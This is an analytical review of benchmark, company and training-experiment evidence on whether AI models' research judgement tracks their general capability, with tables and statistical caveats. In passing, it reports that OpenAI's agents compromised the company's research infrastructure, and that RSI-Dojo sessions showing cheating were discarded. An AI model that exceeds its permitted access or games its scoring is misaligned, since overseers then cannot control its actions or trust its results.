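Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked language models which had done better on the papers' benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the fine-tuning it scored 51.9%, and the reasoning model o3 scored about the same as that.

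The untrained models may have done better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so flipping a coin for each question would score 25%, not 50%. GPT-4.1 could have reached 51.9% by answering consistently on three-quarters of the pairs and getting 69% of those right.

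Experts find the task hard too. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs about language processing to 25 researchers, with five researchers on each topic. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

The same training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This suggests that specialized training works better on a more capable model, though GPT-3.5 Turbo also had less information about recent research.

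Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on most of them. It scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% at high reasoning effort. Because a small specialist beat a much stronger general model, this looks like good evidence that research judgement is separable from general capability.

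The lead disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of the other trained versions reached 49.1%. Some of the skill transferred to Wen and colleagues' pairs, where that version scored 67.5%, but Mule and colleagues did not test GPT-5 there. Much of what the small model learned was probably which methods do well on language leaderboards.

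Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested general models on 1,000 choices that a research agent had faced. Each choice was between two candidate programs, and the models had to predict which would lead to the better result after further work. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 64.7% and 67.4%, where chance is 50%. Their scores were close even though their general capability, as measured by ECI, ranges from 150 to 157.7. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and a gap of under three percentage points could be random variation.

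Running small experiments helped far more than switching models. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it could spend five minutes on pilot runs before choosing, and to 84.0% when it had four hours.

### Agreement with experts

Some tests compare a model's judgement with people's opinions instead of with experimental results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and asked models to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, although it was among the strongest general models when it came out.

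A model could do badly on TASTE and still predict results well, because TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, yet the majority was right on fewer than half of the pairs. The TASTE result therefore does not necessarily show that judgement lags behind general capability.

Predicting what other researchers will do is also a doubtful measure of research judgement. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gather citations faster. They did poorly, but the paper says citations may be a flawed measure of taste. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, compared four models' forecasts with later papers. Two Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, which beat the newer Qwen3.5-9B. This ranking does not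 appear to follow general capability, but the Qwen2.5 forecasts were also broader, which may have made them easier to fulfil.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

A researcher choosing among many experiments needs to know roughly how much each would help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench competitions, then ran each change once. Five models tried to predict the new scores. The table gives results for the 269 changes that could be analyzed. R² is the share of variance that the predictions and results have in common.

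| Model | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, picking Opus 5.5's favorite from a large set of ideas would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came last of the five models, which fits its general capability, about nine ECI points below GPT-6 Astra's. It had come third of nine on PostTrainBench, which suggests that doing well at post-training does not guarantee good forecasts, although its rivals here were stronger. Five models are too few to show how closely forecasting follows ECI, and Bansal and colleagues did not compare the models with humans.

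Jaffe and Sherburn asked models from GPT-4 Turbo onwards to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. On their scale, predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.61, and unavoidable noise accounts for at least 0.21. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and the best models have closed roughly half of the gap between those two figures. Forecasting would be expected to improve steadily across generations if it followed general capability, but release date could explain the improvement equally well.

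Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that records of past experiments can matter more than the choice of model. They collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which together used about 172,000 H100 GPU-hours. In one setting, training a small language model, they asked 13 models to rank untried changes by how much each would help. Without records of earlier experiments, the rank correlation between predictions and results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With 320 such records in the prompt, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90. The weakest model with records (Mistral Large 3) did slightly better than the strongest without them (Claude Opus 5).

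Experience can make up for a lack of general ability. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments beat Opus 5 in four of five settings when Opus 5 had no access to the records. But the method did much worse when its records came only from other settings, with an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.63 for Opus 5 without records.

The lookup method predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, would help in a setting called Nanochat, because changes involving Muon had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. Opus 5 without records predicted the loss almost exactly. Records of past experiments are enough for judging familiar experiments, but general understanding seems to matter when conditions change.

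### Proposing ideas that work

The ability to judge ideas is easier to test than the ability to produce good ones, because someone has to carry out each new idea. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Each researcher received one idea at random, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution.

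*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers gave the AI ideas an expected effectiveness score of 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. After execution, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, which is a reason to distrust any test that rates proposals without carrying them out.

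The study cannot show whether the gap shrinks as models improve. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the account of the group's earlier work in *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than 30 ECI points below today's leading models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, provide the best evidence here that research judgement can be trained separately from general capability. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained, then tested its proposals on tasks it had not seen. For models that write text from left to right, its proposals reduced error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Before this training, Qwen's proposals had made the models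 worse on average. Giving GPT-6-sol the records of 300 experiments did not improve its average result.

Although its averages were higher, the trained model beat GPT-6-sol in only 57% of head-to-head comparisons on the same tasks, and in 52% when GPT-6-sol had the records. Its average lead therefore came mostly from the size of its gains and losses rather than from how often it won. On diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, it won 72% of comparisons even when GPT-6-sol had the records. Unlike Mule and colleagues' result, this one comes from new experiments, but it covers only one kind of research and one strong competing model.

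### Spending a compute budget

TasteVal comes closest to testing judgment over a whole project. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but it can't write or run experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each project has 40 hours of computing time on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, at least two per task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

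The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

where both have to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. For models far from expert level, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it through comparisons with other models.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier of the 20 models in the main comparison, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 has 1.7, GPT-6 Astra 1.6 and GPT-5 0.12. The multiplier follows ECI closely. It doubled with every 15.7 ECI points up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale account for 95% of the variance among the 17 models that were at the frontier when they were released. This is strong evidence that judgment varies with general capability.

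Whether judgement is accelerating is less clear. Measured by the quality of final results instead of computing time, progress has been steady, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant break. Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than the experts'. Scores rise slowly late in a project, so a small improvement in the result can correspond to a large saving in time. Judgement could therefore rise in proportion to general capability on one measure but not on the other.

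When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might speed up, the share of runs in which better research taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that models improve equally fast at choosing problems, a skill TasteVal doesn't test.

Real research also lacks TasteVal's clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.5. The stronger model still did better, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Neither the 540 AI solutions they classified nor the experts' solutions contained a truly new component.

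Six models have taken both TasteVal and PostTrainBench and have ECI values, which allows a rough check for a shared research skill.

| Model | ECI | TasteVal multiplier | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 0.59 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.47 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 0.84 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 0.45 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.21 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 0.50 | 28.6 |

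The rank correlation with ECI is 0.43 for TasteVal and 0.54 for PostTrainBench. If the two tests had only general capability in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.43 × 0.54 = 0.23, but it is 0.77. GPT-5.4 comes last on both tests, and on TasteVal it scores below the older GPT-5.2. Its weak PostTrainBench result may therefore reflect poor judgement as well as an unhelpful harness.

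A shared research skill would explain the surplus, but with six models the 95% interval for the 0.77 runs from about −0.1 to 0.97, which includes 0.23. Both Claude models also beat GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on both tests, so the surplus may reflect the general strength at agentic work that Epoch AI found in Claude models. The Claude coding agent in TasteVal may also suit Claude Researchers best.

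## Evidence from inside AI companies

Public benchmarks test research skill on small projects with clear scores. AI companies can also observe how their models, including unreleased ones, perform on the research that produces the next models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published evidence of this kind in 2026. However, each company chose what to disclose, and most of the measures are less than a year old.

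### Capability indices at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, shows this index bending upward. The slope after a chosen breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the breakpoint.

The range is wide because one strong model can greatly change a growth rate measured over a few months. Suppose an index rises by one point a month for a year, and a model released two months later scores six points higher. The index then rises by three points a month after month 12, which is 3 times the earlier rate. If the measurement starts at month 8 instead, the rise is ten points in six months, or only 1.7 times the earlier rate.

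Despite the bend and very strong scores on well-defined tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers. The model's research skill may still have risen, because replacing a researcher is a fixed bar and a model can improve greatly while staying below it.

METR later examined the same index with more data. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

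The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

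METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. However, METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025.

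dprkay (2026) replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. Training a larger model could cause such a jump, which would not repeat every year. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, offers a different cause. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times, and Anthropic's may simply be the same effect of reasoning training arriving later. Nobody credited the 2024 doubling to AI agents, which were too weak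 at the time to help much.

If reasoning training caused the bend, Anthropic's index should now follow a steeper but straight line. If AI assistance caused it, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, and other companies that rely heavily on similar assistants should see a bend too.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

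This is some evidence that heavy use of AI for coding isn't enough to change the trend in an index of general capability. But about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, so its AI systems may have done less of the research than Anthropic's. The company's account has also changed. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

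The AECI result also suggests, roughly, that capability measured in task length grew much more than the speed of research did. Epoch AI's public trend is 14 points a year, which corresponds to tasks about seven times as long by its rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points. Over roughly the same year, Anthropic's pace of progress rose by a factor of about 1.9.

That comparison mixes two different units, and the speed of research depends on people and computing power as well as AI. Research may also speed up slowly until AI can do nearly all of the work, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes.

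### Anthropic's judgments about automated research

The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now score near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. So these tests can no longer show whether research skill is keeping up with general capability.

Measures of daily work have more room to rise. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

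The rise is probably less sudden than it looks. Claude leads a task only if it completes most of it, so going from doing 45% of every task to 55% would raise the share of tasks it leads from zero to 100%. Staff may also have started giving Claude broader prompts once they trusted it more. The figure shows that Claude took over more of the work, but it can't show that Claude's research skill grew 26-fold or outpaced its general capability.

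In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. In the public version of a report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators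 implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The disagreement is small, since 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" are nearly the same estimate. The estimates also provide little evidence about whether research skill is a separable factor, because a company's research pace depends on how many models it runs, how well its staff use them and how much work it hands over to them. Two companies with equally skilled models could therefore get quite different speed-ups.

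### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of what happens when researchers hand tasks to AI agents. The first of its two reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

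OpenAI measured success with an agentic classifier, an AI system that judges the outcomes of the tasks researchers had assigned. It grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups from January to July. But in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

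The September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published success rate would be 57% (40 of 70), while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Open-ended work probably loses more cases this way than debugging does, because it is harder to tell whether an agent chose a good experiment than whether a program runs.

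The second report, from November, uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups. The table adds the odds of success (successes per failure).

| Estimated human time | March | October | Odds in March | Odds in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
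| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Between March and October, the odds roughly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones. OpenAI's models also became more capable overall during these months, so the increase is what one would expect if research skill follows general capability. But data from two dates can't show how closely research skill and general capability are related, since almost anything that improved over the period would show the same pattern.

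OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. This could change the average success rate considerably, because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI estimates that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving (running finished models for users). If researchers had delegated only serving code at first, and monitoring had then grown to 39% of the tasks, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

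The real mix includes many more kinds of work and probably changed less than that. But the September report lists monitoring runs among the kinds of agent work that grew notably since January, so some of the measured improvement may come from delegating more of what agents already did well.

The figures could also understate the improvement. The September report describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, and they may also have given agents harder tasks within each time group. A cleaner test would give each new model the same saved set of real tasks from March, with the code and data as they were in March.

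Some agents may also have failed tasks because security measures limited their access, rather than because they lacked skill. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. From August 7, researchers could run the Astra model only in higher-security environments.

### What OpenAI's agents are not doing

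OpenAI's September report classifies its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. Between January and August, the agents' text output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

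This small share is weak evidence that agents plan badly. Deciding to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for the next one takes thousands of lines. Researchers may also prefer to make such decisions themselves, regardless of what the agents can do. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's interviews are more informative. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

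In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or alternatively 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60% of the team could do the work of the whole team, the agents would make each person about 1.67 times as productive. The survey answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and they have some of the same weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's survey.

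Usage grew much faster than success rates. Agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every human workday in mid-August, and averaged 5.7 workdays a day per researcher in October. The median researcher's daily use was worth just over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though part of that increase may come from switching to more expensive models. An agent that fails ten times also uses more hours than one that succeeds the first time, so these numbers are poor measures of ability.

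OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) includes the company's own version of ECI, as well as lines of code and numbers of experiments. Such an index measures whether research is producing better models, but it can't separate the contribution of agents from that of people or computing power. Experiment counts have the same problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

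### Ramez Naam's comparison with ECI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these records contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam uses ECI scores to estimate the length of tasks that models should be able to complete with 80% success on METR's scale. These tasks are 33 times as long as those that OpenAI's agents complete at that rate inside the company, and 41 times as long as those that Google's agents complete inside Google.

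Those ratios compare estimates for the same models. Naam also estimates a task length of 26.7 hours for the strongest models as of September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's ratio is four times as large with the strongest models as with matched models.

The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since few of METR's original tasks are that long. Naam extends the relation between ECI and task length beyond most of the tasks used to establish it, and small errors in the relation grow with every doubling of task length.

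Even where METR has good measurements, its scale differs from OpenAI's. METR times people doing its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take. METR's tasks also come with full instructions and a way to check the result. A researcher at OpenAI might give an agent a vague request, leave out something it needs to know, or change the aim halfway through. If someone then had to intervene, the task would not count as an unaided success.

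The 80% standard makes such problems much worse. In OpenAI's March data, the odds of success halved from one time group to the next, or with each doubling of task length. At that rate, agents succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) on tasks a quarter as long as those on which they succeed half the time (odds of 1 to 1).

Suppose that 15% of real tasks are impossible because the agent lacks access or the request is mistaken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, or odds of 16 to 1. The task length for 80% success would fall to a quarter of its previous value, while the length for 50% success would fall by only 30%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent could reach 80% only by succeeding on every possible task. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of three objections to the comparison.

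The choice of standard also affects how fast the agents seem to improve. A rough calculation can extend OpenAI's two time groups to other task lengths by assuming that the odds change by a constant factor each time the length doubles.

| Standard | Task length in March | Task length in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

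The figure for 80% success in October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Naam finds that the internal task length at this standard grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts imply, and the second row of the table is consistent with this. But at 50% success, the task length grew 2.6-fold over seven months (first row), doubling about every five months. The public ECI trend implies not much more growth over the same period, a 3.1-fold increase.

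The calculation uses only two time groups for each month, and the results for 80% success are especially sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the task length for 80% success would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the length for 50% success would hardly change. Claims that internal progress is much slower than progress on benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the task length for 80% success, which is hard to estimate from these figures.

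The gap in level is harder to dismiss. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra is at least ten ECI points stronger, so by Epoch AI's rule its horizon should be more than 58 hours. If OpenAI's researchers mostly used GPT-6 Astra in October, their agents' horizon of 2.2 hours would be less than 4% of that. Even with the wide uncertainty in METR's estimate, real research tasks seem much harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

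Naam has good reason to object when forecasters apply benchmark task lengths directly to real research. But a gap between the two lengths doesn't show that research ability is separate from general capability. If the internal task length were always a thirtieth of the length on METR's scale, research ability would follow general capability perfectly. A steadily widening gap would be better evidence of separation, but only if both measures used the same standard of success and the mix of delegated tasks stayed the same.

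### Separate skills or tasks of unequal difficulty

A single ability could explain the gap between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code if serving code is harder, just as one model scores differently on ECI's easier and harder benchmarks. The gap therefore doesn't show that agents have one research skill and lack another.

Task length alone probably can't explain a gap this large. The odds of success are about eleven times as high for monitoring as for serving code. Going by OpenAI's October data, one task would have to be about 40 times as long as the other to produce such a gap, like a ten-hour job and a fifteen-minute one. In the March data, where success falls faster as tasks get longer, it would still have to be about eleven times as long.

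But a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Model-serving code has to be correct and fast on particular hardware, and a single bug can make it useless. Monitoring training runs may be easier to get right by luck. If 70% of runs had no problems, an agent that never raised an alarm could be right 70% of the time, depending on how OpenAI counts success.

Results from newer models could help decide between the two explanations. If one ability drives both success rates and the tasks are equally sensitive to it, a model that raised the rate for monitoring from 79% to 90% should also raise the rate for serving code from 25% to about 44%. If the rate for serving code stayed at 25% for several generations while monitoring kept improving, it would be more likely that serving code depends on a separate skill.

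The evidence would be even clearer if models ranked differently on different kinds of work. If two models attempted the same tasks, and one did better at monitoring while the other did better at serving code, by more than chance could explain, a single ability could not account for the results. Success rates from one company's agents over one period can't provide either test.

In METR's November update of its time-horizon measure, which includes longer and more open-ended tasks, models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

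A model can improve a lot while still scoring zero. But its judgment could also plausibly lag, because training with rewards works best when a computer can check the answers, and it can take months to see whether a new research direction has succeeded.

If this explanation is right, the weakness extends beyond machine-learning research, since scoring philosophical arguments has nothing to do with training models. Skill at monitoring runs and fixing code would improve along with other skills whose results a computer can check, and skill at choosing research directions would improve along with other kinds of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results dropped when they hid the scoring method, which fits this pattern, though only weakly.

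## Experiments that train or equip models for machine-learning research

Experiments that train a single model can show whether one ability depends on another, which correlations across models can't. If training a model only on machine-learning research also raises its scores in science, law and mathematics, performance in research and in those subjects probably depends on the same underlying ability. If only the research scores rise, developers can improve research skill on its own. The reverse experiment is to train the same model on other subjects and test whether its research improves.

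Several groups have trained models to do machine-learning research since 2025, and the models' research scores rose sharply. But nobody seems to have published general capability scores from before and after the training, so half of the first experiment is still missing.

### How RSI-Dojo trained two models

RSI-Dojo is the training experiment closest to AI improving AI. In November 2026, Gao and colleagues used it to teach two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to post-train smaller models.

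To collect tasks, Gao and colleagues searched three years of papers from seven major conferences for new datasets, and added tasks from InspectAI, an evaluation platform. This gave 547 candidates. For each one, an AI agent found the data, installed the software and checked that the scoring worked, which left 315. Gao and colleagues then dropped tasks with unreliable scoring and tasks that were too easy or too hard for a model to learn much from. They kept a task only if GPT-5-mini beat a small base model by at least ten percentage points. The final 281 tasks cover ten fields, the largest being general question answering (32%) and safety (15%).

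Frontier models then attempted the tasks for up to five hours per session. Even these models often trained on too few examples or did not submit a final model, so Gao and colleagues added warnings against these mistakes to the instructions. In samples of 100 sessions, the warnings raised the share worth keeping from 42% to 56%. They discarded sessions that showed bad habits or cheating, or that did not improve the small model, and fine-tuned the two Qwen models on the remaining 324.

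Both models were then tested on PostTrainBench, which has 28 combinations of small model and target test. The models had the same tools before and after training and did not see the extra warnings.

| | 9B before | 9B after | 35B before | 35B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench score | 7.72 | 16.46 | 13.08 | 29.95 |
| Combinations with a completed training run | 10 | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| Combinations where the small model improved | 1 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
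| Share of training attempts that helped | 15% | 12% | 25% | 35% |

Its final score put the 35B model narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same harness, but well behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Much of the gain came from getting training to work at all. Before its own training, the 35B model improved the small model in 11 combinations. If it had improved 26 combinations by the same average amount, its score would have been about 20.6, which accounts for 7.6 of the 16.9 points it gained. The rest came from larger improvements. This rough calculation ignores the targets' different weights. For the 9B model, the same calculation accounts for only about 2.7 of the 8.7 points gained, but that estimate relies on the only combination the model improved before its own training.

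### What the models learned

The trained agents' early gains usually came from fixing basic settings. They updated all of a small model's parameters, whereas other agents often used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added parameters. They also set the end-of-text token correctly, so that the small model stopped at the end of its answer.

Better data choices also helped. For school arithmetic, the 35B agent picked two large collections of worked solutions, filtered them, and continued training at a lower learning rate. In later rounds, successful agents often studied the small model's mistakes and tested it on the whole target benchmark instead of a small sample.

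The 35B agent did less well on two tests for which it had few or no good examples to copy. One was AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. RSI-Dojo has many hard mathematics tasks, but the frontier models rarely made progress on them, so the filter removed most of those sessions. The other was Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests such as creative writing. Large gains there often come from training on a bigger model's answers, and none of the 324 sessions used that method.

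### Two readings of the result

The 35B model's gain of 16.87 points on PostTrainBench looks like strong evidence that research skill is separable from general ability. Published scores suggest that each extra ECI point goes with 0.9 to 2.1 more points on the benchmark. For general ability alone to explain the gain, the model's ECI would have had to rise by about 8 to 19 points, and 324 sessions seem unlikely to have raised it that much.

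But PostTrainBench closely resembles the training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their training tasks mainly cover similar work, and the agents used similar tools in both. Learning to set an end-of-text token raises the score without making a model better at other research, such as designing a new architecture. The result may therefore show that practice works well for one kind of research task, rather than that research skill as a whole is separable from general capability.

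The 35B model was also fine-tuned on sessions from stronger models, which may have given it knowledge that a model of its size would not have found by itself. However, those models were weaker than GLM-5.2, whose score the 35B model matched. A model can apparently outperform the models it learns from if it is trained only on their best sessions.

The training may also have improved skills other than research. The 35B model completed a training run in 15 of the 28 combinations beforehand and in all 28 afterward, which could reflect greater skill at long computer tasks in general. Gao and colleagues did not run general benchmarks on either model, so their results can't rule this out.

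### Learning from results instead of teachers

Reinforcement learning can remove the need for a stronger teacher. The model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This is slow for machine-learning research because each attempt may involve training a model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened the attempts by creating tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each. One task was adapted from classifying animal pictures to classifying road damage, with a hidden rule that determines the right answers. The time to run an agent's code fell from about 200 seconds to under 15.

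On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters trained in this way won 20% to 67% more medals than versions that had learned only by imitation. The skill also carried over to harnesses that the models had not used in training.

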